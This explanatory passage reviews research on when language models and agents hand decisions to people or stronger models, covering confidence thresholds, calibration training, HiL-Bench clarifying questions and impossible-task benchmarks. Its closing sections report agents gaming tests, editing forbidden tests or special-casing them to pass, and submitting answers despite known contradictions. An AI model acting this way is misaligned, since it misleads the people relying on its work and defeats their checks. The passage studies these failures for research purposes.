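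In the benefits office, where the system has a 55 per cent chance of being right on the harder claims, GPT-5-mini or Qwen3.5-9B would escalate roughly half of them, and the choice of which half would be close to arbitrary. These figures are rough. Every model escalated less as accuracy rose, but for several the decline was uneven.

### Confidence without the signal

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the signal, so each model had only its own estimate of its accuracy. If a model escalated 30 per cent of loan cases without the signal, and had also escalated 30 per cent when the signal put accuracy at 85 per cent, they would infer that the model's own estimate was 85 per cent.

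By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66 per cent). Their actual average accuracy was between 75 and 80 per cent, while their self-estimates ranged from 76 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B to 97 per cent for Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral was the most overconfident model but also among the most likely to escalate, so overconfidence and readiness to escalate do not help predict each other.

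A model's confidence estimates can be accurate on average but far off on some kinds of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80 per cent, and its actual accuracy was 78 per cent. But its estimates were 38 points too low on some loan cases and 27 points too high on some toxicity cases. An office that tested it on a mixture of work would have judged it well calibrated.

The inference assumes that a model keeps the same threshold when it no longer has the figure. A fifth dataset gives some reason to doubt this. Six of the models were asked whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable accident, and they escalated between 68 and 100 per cent of cases, with or without the signal. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider this a proper response to questions with no right answer. But the models might instead have learned to escalate this subject without estimating their accuracy,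 and they could be doing the same with loans and insults.

### Telling a model what errors cost

If a model escalates too often or too rarely for the job, the simplest remedy is to tell it what is at stake. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence to the prompt saying that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75 per cent. They also let the models reason at greater length before deciding, and scored every decision against that threshold.

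| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change helped Qwen3.5-9B much by itself. More reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, and the two effects cancelled out. GPT-5-mini improved with each change separately, perhaps because users cannot turn its reasoning off entirely, so it could reason about the cost even at the lowest setting.

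The first row understates the models' performance. They had not been told that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, so they had no way to know that they should escalate at 70 per cent accuracy. The stated-cost row is a fairer baseline. Reasoning improves on it by about 15 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 11 for GPT-5-mini, though the runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition. Even in the best result, GPT-5-mini gets about one decision in eight wrong on a task that only requires reading a percentage and comparing it with 75.

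### Training on worked calculations

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next trained Qwen3.5-9B on written-out examples of the calculation. The model had to multiply the error rate (100 per cent minus the accuracy from the signal) by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was more than 1. With an accuracy of 80 per cent and a cost ratio of 4, the result is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the model should act. The examples covered hotel bookings, loans and toxic comments, at six cost ratios from 2 to 50.

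The trained model made the right decision every time on all four datasets, except on hotel bookings when the prompt gave the costs in dollars, where it scored 98.3 per cent. The test used the same six cost ratios as the training, so the main evidence that the method generalises is the model's performance on the film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

When the signal was removed, accuracy fell to 84.7 per cent on hotel bookings and 84.0 per cent on loans. The model still wrote out the calculation and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure it used, usually between 75 and 85 per cent.

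The score of 84 per cent is less than a partial success, because an invented figure in that range leads to the same decision on every case at a given cost ratio. At a ratio of 2 the model always acts, and at 8, 10, 20 or 50 it always escalates. Those fixed decisions are mostly right because the stakes are lopsided enough to determine the right choice regardless of the case. At a ratio of 4, where the right choice depends on the case, the model was right only 48 to 68 per cent of the time. A program that assumed 80 per cent accuracy for every case, without reading any of them, would have made nearly all the same choices.

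So the training taught the model to apply a rule to a number that somebody else supplied. This is useful when a reliable number exists, for example from a separate classifier with a long record on similar claims. But an office that has such a number can make the comparison in one line of ordinary code, without a language model. Producing the number is harder and requires the model to tell the cases it will get wrong from the ones it will get right. The training did not improve that ability.

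### When the model has to judge for itself

No one seems to have repeated this experiment directly on newer models, but several 2026 studies test parts of it. Nearly all of them use factual questions and let the model abstain, but no human takes over the case when it does.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 4,326 short questions. The prompts stated how much credit an abstention would earn. At a threshold of 75 per cent, for example, abstaining earns 75 per cent of the credit for a right answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent, each scored lower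 than a program that abstained every time.

Kalai and colleagues attribute the habit to the tests developers use to judge their models. Most benchmarks give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical one that abstains. As a simple remedy, they had models answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. When a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also improved the scores of the other three models.

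Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found even less response when they varied the penalty for wrong answers from a tenth of a point to 100 points. The ten models they tested went on answering almost everything. Three of them, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick, had also been tested by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju. The result is surprising for GPT-5-nano and Maverick because in that study, when given an accuracy signal and the option to escalate, they had handed cases off until accuracy passed 90 per cent.

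This counts against treating an escalation threshold as a fixed trait of a model. The two experiments used different questions, only one included an accuracy figure, and the alternative to answering was "escalate to a human" in one and "lose no points" in the other. Any of these differences might explain the reversal. A company would therefore do better to measure the threshold with the prompts and cases its system will handle, since a measurement from another setting may suggest the opposite tendency.

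Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows that wording alone can greatly change how often a model abstains. In tests of 12 versions of small open models at a stated threshold of 75 per cent, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent should have increased abstention, but it reduced it by less than one point. The 91 per cent rate on its own could therefore be mistaken for caution.

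Moon also told the model how likely its own candidate answer was to be correct, much as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when those two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent increased their abstentions by only about three points.

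Language models do seem to have a usable sense of their own uncertainty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. The model's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second far better than the difficulty of the question did, and its implicit confidence threshold for answering was about 77 per cent. In another model, Gemma 3 27B, they altered the internal activity by adding a pattern associated with high or low confidence. The model abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions at the low-confidence extreme and 7.0 per cent at the high-confidence extreme, which is good evidence that confidence influences the decision to abstain rather than merely correlating with it.

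GPT-4o's threshold of 77 per cent is close to the ideal for a cost ratio of 4, but the model would probably hand off many questions it could answer correctly. It got 63.7 per cent of the questions right when it had to answer. When it was allowed to abstain, it did so on 56.6 per cent, and it answered 30.0 per cent correctly and 13.4 per cent wrongly. If its underlying answers stayed much the same, it would have got about three in five of the skipped questions right. The prompt included advice to be cautious and a false warning that some questions might have no correct option.

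Kumaran and colleagues found that models abstained more as an instructed threshold rose, which seems to conflict with Moon and with Wang and colleagues. However, Kumaran and colleagues' prompt told models to choose an answer, rate its chance of being right, compare that with the threshold, and then answer or abstain. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B likewise did best when they had both a stated cost and room to reason about it. Models may be able to apply a threshold when something makes them go through the comparison, and otherwise follow their default behavior. This explanation is incomplete, since Wang and colleagues also told models to use their confidence in deciding and saw almost no change. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o also had little effect on Gemma, and Kumaran and colleagues had to try 20 paraphrases for that model.

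### Training the estimate as well as the rule

A more ambitious kind of training gives the model a threshold but no accuracy figure, and rewards it for answering only when its real chance of being right meets that threshold. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer incurs a penalty that grows with the threshold. Earlier attempts produced models that behaved the same at every threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) found a mathematical reason for this.

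The usual training method has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose half the answers are right. At a threshold of 50 per cent, a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets −1. At 90 per cent, they get 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. After the subtraction and division, the rewards are 1 and −1 at both thresholds, so training does little to make the model treat the two differently.

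He and colleagues dropped the division, so the 90 per cent case now yields 5 and −5. They also scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds, more strongly as training went on, because the largest penalties would otherwise have outweighed all the others. This does not change when answering is better than abstaining. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way abstained on about 19 per cent of questions at a threshold of 10 per cent and about 49 per cent at a threshold of 90 per cent. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68 to 81 per cent.

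These are averages over eight benchmarks, and the method worked much better on mathematics than on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, a larger model trained the same way was right 8.3 per cent of the time when it had to answer everything. When it could abstain, its accuracy fell short of the requested level by 37 points on average. This implies that only about 9 per cent of the answers it chose to give were right, so it had learned to answer fewer of these questions but hardly to pick the ones it knew.

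Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a threshold, but the result was more fragile. The training examples used thresholds of 50 and 90 per cent. At 30 per cent, where the model should have answered more freely than at 50, it answered 17 per cent of questions instead of 31. At a threshold of 75 per cent, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered from 1 per cent to more than 93. Training at four thresholds put the answer rates in the right order, but the model was still vulnerable to that sentence. The same training worked better on a different model, so the failure may not be general.

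*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* instead trains the model only to state a good estimate and leaves the comparison to ordinary code.

That 2025 paper averages the reward over all thresholds, so a model does best by stating its true chance of being right. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for placing its right answers above a cut-off and its wrong answers below it, and adjusts the cut-off for several tolerances for error.

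Keeping the rule in code helped the models that Wang and colleagues tested. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, applying the rule to GPT-5-nano's stated confidence raised its score from −0.688 to −0.004, where 0 is the score for never answering. But none of the ten models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Flash reached only −0.169, because its stated confidence averaged 89 per cent and it was right far less often. Even when code applies the threshold correctly, it can let through wrong answers if the model's confidence estimate is wrong.

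A separate model can supply the estimate. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) left Qwen3-14B's answers unchanged and trained a selector to judge which of them to release. On trivia questions like those in the selector's training, the share of questions answered rose from 20.2 to 30.9 per cent, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent. On a second set of questions, the selector still did worse than never answering. Training the answering model with reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain, although the training budget was small.

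Moon found the same problem when external code applied the threshold. After calibration on one set of trivia questions, the method scored worse than abstaining every time on another set at a threshold of 75 per cent. The worked-calculation training had carried over perfectly to film ratings, but there the prompt supplied an accuracy figure for each new case, whereas a calibrated threshold relies on an estimate learned from old cases.

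A good estimate of how likely a model is to be wrong does not settle what it should do next. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests models on synthetic medical cases with missing evidence, where they can decide, ask for more information or defer to a clinician. Separating asking from deferring shows differences between models that a choice between answering and abstaining hides. However, the test cannot score deferrals as right or wrong, because there is no clinically validated standard for when a model should hand a case to a clinician.

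## Do agents notice during a task that they need a person, and can they learn to?

Unlike a model that predicts whether a hotel guest will keep a booking, an agent working through a longer task often does not have the whole case in front of it when it decides whether to escalate. The benefits system might read a claim, check the tax register and start drafting a decision before it finds the May payment. It then has to notice the conflict, work out that no file will explain it, and ask a caseworker a question specific enough to answer.

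Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI built a test of this skill, described in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. It uses 300 tasks that leading models could usually do when the instructions were complete. Half were changes to real software, and half were questions to answer by writing a database query. Annotators then altered the instructions and files to create 1,131 gaps, three to five in each task. In 42 per cent of the gaps a necessary value is missing, in 36 per cent the request has several reasonable readings, and in 22 per cent two instructions conflict. The rules excluded any gap that an experienced developer could fill from habit, such as how many times to retry a failed connection.

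### One task, step by step

To illustrate, a single database task could combine three of the paper's sample gaps. A user wants the average overall rating of overcrowded schools in northern California, but the schools named in the request are in the south. The agent can see that conflict as soon as it reads the request. The other two gaps appear only when it opens the database, where seven columns with similar labels could each hold the overall rating and nothing defines "overcrowded".

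The agent can ask a simulated person questions through a tool named ask_human(). A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, generates the replies using a list of the gaps and their answers. If the agent asks which column holds the overall rating, it gets the exact answer, but if it asks for general guidance on the requirements, the reply is "irrelevant question".

Suppose the agent asks about the region and the column, asks two more questions that are too vague, and then assumes that a school is overcrowded if it has more pupils than places. The query returns a plausible average, but it is almost certainly wrong because the agent guessed one of the three things it needed to know. The user could not tell this from the output.

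Trinh and colleagues ran each model under three conditions: with no one to ask, with ask_human(), and with all the missing information supplied at the start. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts was correct. To check that agents discover the gaps as they work, they also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and ask_human() but no access to the databases. The share of gaps it asked about fell from 61 to 11 per cent.

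### Scoring the questions

An agent could find most of the gaps by asking about everything, which would make it slower than doing the work by hand. **Ask-F1** is a score that penalises both too few questions and too many. It combines recall, the share of the gaps that the agent asked about, with precision, the share of its questions that were about a gap:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

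In the paper's example, an agent finds four of five gaps (80 per cent) by asking 50 questions, only four of which (8 per cent) are on target. Its score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or about 14.5 per cent. A simple average would be 44 per cent, which is too high for an agent that wasted 46 questions.

The agent in the schools example had a precision of two in four and a recall of two in three, so its Ask-F1 was 57 per cent, but it still failed the task. Ask-F1 gives credit for each gap the agent asks about, while a correct result generally requires all of them.

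### What the models did

Trinh and colleagues tested four leading models of early 2026. (The text of the paper gives slightly different figures in places; these come from its main table.)

| Domain | Model | Passed, everything supplied | Passed, someone to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
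| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

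Every model's success rate fell by more than half when it had to ask for the missing information, partly because one missed gap usually spoils the task. If Opus 4.6 had an independent 61 per cent chance of asking about each gap, it would ask about all four gaps in a typical database task about 14 per cent of the time. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts would be about 36 per cent, which is close to its actual pass rate. The same calculation gives GPT-5.4 less than 1 per cent, far below its actual 17.3 per cent, so its successes must be concentrated in tasks where the gaps were easy to spot.

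The two GPT models asked few questions, between one and two per task. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but nearly two-thirds of them did not address an actual gap. In the software tasks no model asked about more than 37 per cent of the gaps, whereas Gemini and Claude asked about roughly 60 per cent in the database tasks. The GPT models asked about a small share of the gaps in both domains, and a somewhat smaller share in the database tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models miss so many gaps in software tasks because they know general engineering practice so well that they default to it, whereas a term like "overcrowded" is more obviously specific to one database.

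With no one to ask, the models passed almost none of the tasks because of how Trinh and colleagues chose them. They kept a task only if the models they used for checking passed it no more than 5 per cent of the time without the tool. In ordinary work, many gaps have a customary answer or one that the agent can look up, so an agent with nobody to ask would get some of them right. The near-zero scores therefore cannot measure the harm of removing people from ordinary work. The scores with someone to ask are more informative, because the tasks were not chosen to keep those scores low.

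A language model sorted more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause. One failure shows that an agent may ignore information it already has to avoid leaving a question open. GPT-5.4 had a note that the database had no column named economic_resilience, but it wrote a query using that column anyway.

Trinh and colleagues also report that in 45 per cent of one class of Claude's failures, the model wrote that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. They conclude that Claude detects uncertainty without acting on it. But this figure comes from only 20 database attempts, in which Claude had no one to ask. When ask_human() was available, the figure was 40 per cent, also of 20. That is still worrying, but eight or nine cases are weak evidence for a claim about a whole family of models.

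### Newer models and stronger instructions

Newer models do much better. Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' public ranking, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, on 5 December 2026 with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. These scores appear to be the percentage of tasks passed when the model had someone to ask, since GPT-5.3 Codex has 4.33, close to its combined pass rate of 4 per cent in the paper and far from its Ask-F1 of 28. When they have to ask for information, the leading models now do about as well as Opus 4.6 did when it had all the information from the start.

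Some of the rise probably comes from changes in the testing rather than better models, since Opus 4.6 itself went from 24 per cent in the paper to 38.33 per cent in the ranking. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, and developers may have trained on them or on similar ones. Newer models also don't always score higher. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 50.33 per cent, while the older Gemini 4 Argon scored 62.00 per cent. The pass rate doesn't count needless questions, so the new top-scoring models may be asking for far more of a person's time than they need.

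Instructions can make a large difference without new training. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding tools on HiL-Bench tasks. OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.5, passed 7 per cent with its default instructions. When told that it must ask or fail the task, it passed 53 per cent, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Code, using Opus 4.7, improved only from 3 to 15 per cent. For Claude Code, removing a clause that let it skip a question if it could infer the answer from existing code had more effect than ordering it to ask.

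Every HiL-Bench task has at least three gaps, so ordering an agent to ask for help can hardly go wrong there. The same order might produce many needless handoffs when the instructions are complete. An office that wanted to use such an order would also have to test it on tasks without gaps.

### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues then tried to teach the skill to Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Ask-F1 is a poor reward because the model receives it only at the end of a task and it does not identify which questions were good. So they split it into parts. The model earns 0.3 for each question about a gap and loses 0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats one already answered. At the end, it also earns a reward equal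 to the share of the gaps it found.

The agent in the schools example would score 2 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.67, or about 1.07. The agent that asked 50 questions would score −2.6, less than the zero it would get for asking none. The reward does not depend on whether the agent completes the task correctly.

These numbers in effect set a threshold for escalation, although the paper does not describe them that way. In a task with four gaps, finding one more earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final bonus, or 0.55 in total, and a wasted question carries a penalty of 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new gap is above about 15 per cent. A model that learned this perfectly would ask even if it expected five questions in six to be useless. That may suit a programmer sitting at the keyboard, but a benefits office with a long queue would want a larger penalty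 for wasted questions.

The training used 120 tasks in each domain, with 30 more held back for testing. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, another version of the same paper, chart the effect on Ask-F1:

| Test tasks | Before training | Trained on the other domain | Trained on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Software | 4% | 12% | 21% |

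The success rate also rose, from 11 to 24 per cent on the database tasks and from 1 to 7 per cent on the software tasks. Since the reward did not depend on success, this is good evidence that better questions led to better work. But each domain had only 30 test tasks, so the gains amount to about four more database tasks and two more software tasks.

Training on one domain gave a little under half the benefit in the other. Elfeki and colleagues take this as their strongest evidence that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it cannot resolve alone. The transfer does show that the model learned more than facts about databases. But both domains use the same simulated person and leave three to five gaps per task, so a model could improve in both by learning that something is always missing and that short, specific questions get answers. Testing the trained model on complete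 instructions would help separate the two explanations, since a model that had learned to detect real gaps would ask no questions.

### Escalating to a stronger model

The agent can also ask a more capable model for help. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* describes a policy that decides whether to ask while the weaker model is still writing its answer. At each step, a separate component estimates the chance that the finished answer will be right, partly from signs such as how evenly the model's probabilities are spread over possible next words. These signs are not reliable by themselves, so the component learns how they relate to success from past attempts with known results.

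The basic rule extends the threshold formula for a fallible person. If q is now the stronger model's chance of being right, c_l the cost of calling it and c_w the cost of an error, the junior should hand off when

p < q − c_l/c_w + (cost of the remaining steps)/c_w.

The last term accounts for the remaining work that the junior avoids by handing off. In the paper's simulation, the stronger model is right 90 per cent of the time, and the penalties are 1 for an error, 0.15 for a handoff and 0.002 for each of 40 steps. The threshold starts at about 83 per cent and falls to 75 per cent by the end.

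The rule escalates too early because the junior starts with only a 60 per cent chance of success. It hands off 62 per cent of cases after a single step, when it has almost no evidence. A better policy allows for the fact that another step adds little to the total cost and may settle the question. It keeps the threshold below 10 per cent until the last step, then raises it to 75 per cent. In the simulation, this policy handed off 40 per cent of cases instead of 68 per cent, and accuracy rose from 93.4 to 96.0 per cent at a lower total cost.

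The weak point is again a model that is wrong but appears to be right. When the simulation gave 30 per cent of the failing cases the signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent, and handoffs fell from 47 to 37 per cent of cases. Someone watching only the handoff rate would have thought the model was improving.

A first trial with real models used a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model that could hand off to a 7-billion-parameter one from the same family. It confirmed two of the paper's three preregistered predictions. Escalating midway gave better results with the same resources than waiting for a complete answer, and the estimate became better at separating successes from failures as the answer went on. The trial used one fixed threshold, so it did not test the more patient policy.

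Such a system preserves some of the benefits of handing off to a person. The junior model is still allowed to pass on a task instead of forcing a result. The handoff also leaves a readable record, because it includes the partial reasoning, any tool results and the evidence as text, and supervisors can monitor the running estimate. The stronger model can also check the junior's work, though the simulation assumes that the stronger model is equally reliable on easy and hard cases. Two models from the same family may well fail on the same cases.

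A stronger model would still be missing information. In HiL-Bench the answers exist only on the list behind ask_human(), so without a person to consult it would have to guess what "overcrowded" means, just as the weaker model did. It could not call the claimant's employer about the May payment unless somebody had given it a phone and the authority to use it. It also cannot be held accountable for the decision. An office that replaced its caseworkers with a better model might get fewer reasoning errors, but it would lose both a source of missing information and someone accountable for decisions unless it supplied them in some other way.

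### People who are slow, wrong or absent

The simulated person in HiL-Bench replies at once, always gives the correct answer to a question it accepts, and never gets tired. In the threshold formula, q is 1, and the only downside of asking is the small penalty for a bad question. An agent trained with this simulated person has no reason to doubt an answer, do other work while it waits, or stop if nobody replies.

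In other ways the simulation is stricter than a real colleague. It gives the missing information for only one gap at a time, even if a question covers two. When checked against human judgements, it accepted 91 per cent of the questions it should have accepted. At that rate, an agent that asked one good question about every gap and never rephrased would get all its answers on only about 70 per cent of tasks.

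Simulated people are common in this research because training needs thousands of conversations. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), for example, the simulated user always responds to a clarifying question. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 user simulators with 451 real users and finds that the simulators make tasks easier, so agents appear more successful than they are. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) partly addresses this problem by training assistants on simulated users, under different limits on the number of questions, and then testing them with real people. It measures the burden on those people as well as the quality of the result.

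Wrong answers during training can teach an agent to ask less often. The method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question according to how much the reply helps the agent reach the right answer. With GPT-4o playing the user, the trained model asked for clarification on 87 per cent of ambiguous questions, compared with 46 per cent with a weak 3-billion-parameter model. In a manual check of eight cases, the weak model's reply fitted what the user wanted in only one. Asking less is sensible when the user is usually wrong, but an agent that has learned to do so will ask too little in an office with competent staff. An agent trained on a perfect simulator will ask too much when it works with a caseworker who guesses.

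A better response is to check the answer. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) describes a method in which agents in simulated environments test a person's correction against what they can observe, because the correction may be false. The benefits system could do something similar if a caseworker told it that the May payment was holiday pay but the payroll record listed it as salary. This works only when the agent has evidence to check the answer against, and agents often ask a person because they lack that evidence.

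People may also give unhelpful replies. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tests a method for choosing questions on a simulated user who, one time in five, gives a reply such as "Just go with your best guess." The method does not account for such replies, yet it kept most of its advantage over the alternatives. It nearly matched the best alternative on correctness with about half as many questions when it used the smaller of two models and the user decided when to end the conversation. This is encouraging, but such replies are easier to handle than confident false answers because the agent can tell that it has learned nothing.

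*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the most careful treatment of slow answers. It models several agents sharing one person, who is available in each period with a fixed probability and can answer one question. While an agent waits, it can do other parts of its task or search the records for the answer, and it can withdraw the question if the search succeeds.

Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is in the files, and so less likely that the next search will find it. Suppose there is an even chance that the benefits office's files explain the May payment, and that each search has an even chance of finding the explanation if it is there. The first search has a 25 per cent chance of success. That drops to 17 per cent after one failure and 10 per cent after two. At some point, asking the caseworker is worth more than searching again.

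When an agent should ask depends on more than its own uncertainty. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, since it can keep working while it waits. But its question also delays the other agents' questions, and Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no rule that scores each agent separately is always optimal. Their policy estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. On 864 synthetic cases, its average cost was within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible and 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a trial with language-model agents doing procurement work.

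This policy is calculated, not learned by the agents, and a central controller makes the decisions. It also assumes that every answer is correct and that the person's availability is above zero, so someone will eventually answer each question, though it may take a long time. None of these methods trains an agent for a person who is slow, sometimes wrong and sometimes permanently unavailable. HiL-Bench gives no credit for recognising that the person is permanently unavailable, because an agent that stops and reports an open question fails the task just like one that submits a wrong answer.

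## What models do when the option to hand off is withheld

HiL-Bench gives no credit for stopping, so it cannot show whether allowing an agent to stop changes what it does. Other experiments keep the task the same and add or remove the option to stop. Without that option, the agent is like a benefits system that can only approve or refuse.

### A flag for human intervention

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave agents programming tasks from two existing collections, but altered the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, a specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. Correct code fails that test, so any program that passes has broken the specification. An agent's cheating rate is the share of tasks it passes.

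The harder collection had 349 repair tasks in real software. In one version, the tests required two different results from the same input. GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 per cent and o3 on 49 per cent. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned whatever answer would pass.

The instructions also told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, but stopping did not end the run. The set-up required a fixed number of turns, and each failed submission came back with a list of the tests it had failed. Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task end the run at once by submitting the phrase "flag_for_human_intervention". Cheating fell from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3, but the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Scores on the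 original, solvable tasks dropped only a little, so the agents cannot have flagged solvable tasks very often.

Nobody read the flags, so strictly speaking the agents abstained rather than handed off. The experiment measures how the option to flag changes the agents' behaviour, not what a person reading the flags would have added.

One explanation is that an agent required to submit something will submit something bad, and the exit removes that requirement. Another is that the designer, by offering an exit, tells the agent that stopping is acceptable. If only this permission matters, a sentence in the instructions would work as well as a flag.

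*ImpossibleBench* has some evidence that wording alone can sharply reduce cheating, and some that the option to flag a task reduces it further. On the easier collection, with no flag available, GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of the contradictory tasks under a loose instruction and on 1 per cent when told to stop and explain any flawed test. The same change cut o3's rate from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. On the harder collection, similar wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent, and adding the flag lowered it to 9 per cent. Those agents already had permission to stop, so the flag must have supplied something more.

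Cheating may have fallen because agents had a means to stop, as the pressure explanation requires. But a special phrase for reporting errors may also be harder to overlook than one line in a long prompt. Ending the run also removes later chances to cheat, though this is unlikely to account for much of the fall. Averaged over all models, agents with a single submission still cheated on 33 per cent of these tasks, compared with 38 per cent for agents with several.

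### Newer models with the exit left open

Most of the later experiments always give the model an exit and vary the instructions. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and that a task would be accepted when all its tests passed. Every agent could file a report.

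Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs, and they reported the faulty test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent. Of two models added later, Kimi K3 cheated in 69 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them. These rates depend heavily on the set-up. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7 per cent of a different set of impossible tasks.

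In 97 per cent of the cheating runs, the agents recognised the contradiction in their written reasoning, but only 30 per cent of the reports explained it clearly. Kimi K3 was the most open, explaining it clearly in 70 of its 83 cheating runs, but it still cheated instead of only reporting the problem. The equivalent in the benefits office would be a system that approves the claim with the May payment and attaches a note that the dates do not match.

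Asking the models beforehand would not have revealed any of this. In 200 written dilemmas about taking shortcuts at work, GPT-5.6 Sol had turned down the shortcut every time.

Ozer and Nti then told the agents that if a test contradicted the specification, they should leave it failing and explain the conflict, and that reporting a conflict was "an acceptable outcome". None of the seven models cheated in 280 runs with this instruction. Without it, five of them had cheated, doing so in 88 per cent of their matching runs.

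This is strong evidence that an agent with a way to report a problem may not use it until somebody makes clear that it should. It is weaker evidence that permission itself made the difference, because the added wording also ranked the specification above the tests and forbade agents to fit their code to the faulty test. The agents may just have been obeying that prohibition. Every task also had a faulty test, so the experiment cannot show whether the instruction would cause needless reports when the tests are sound.

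Wording has less effect in some settings. *BAITBENCH* (2026) uses machine-learning tasks with shortcuts that an agent is free to ignore. Judges classed 57 per cent of decisions as reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. Since the shortcuts were optional, pressure to submit something cannot fully explain cheating. The prompt's small effect is weaker evidence about wording, because a general appeal to validity gives an agent less guidance than an instruction about the exact conflict it faces.

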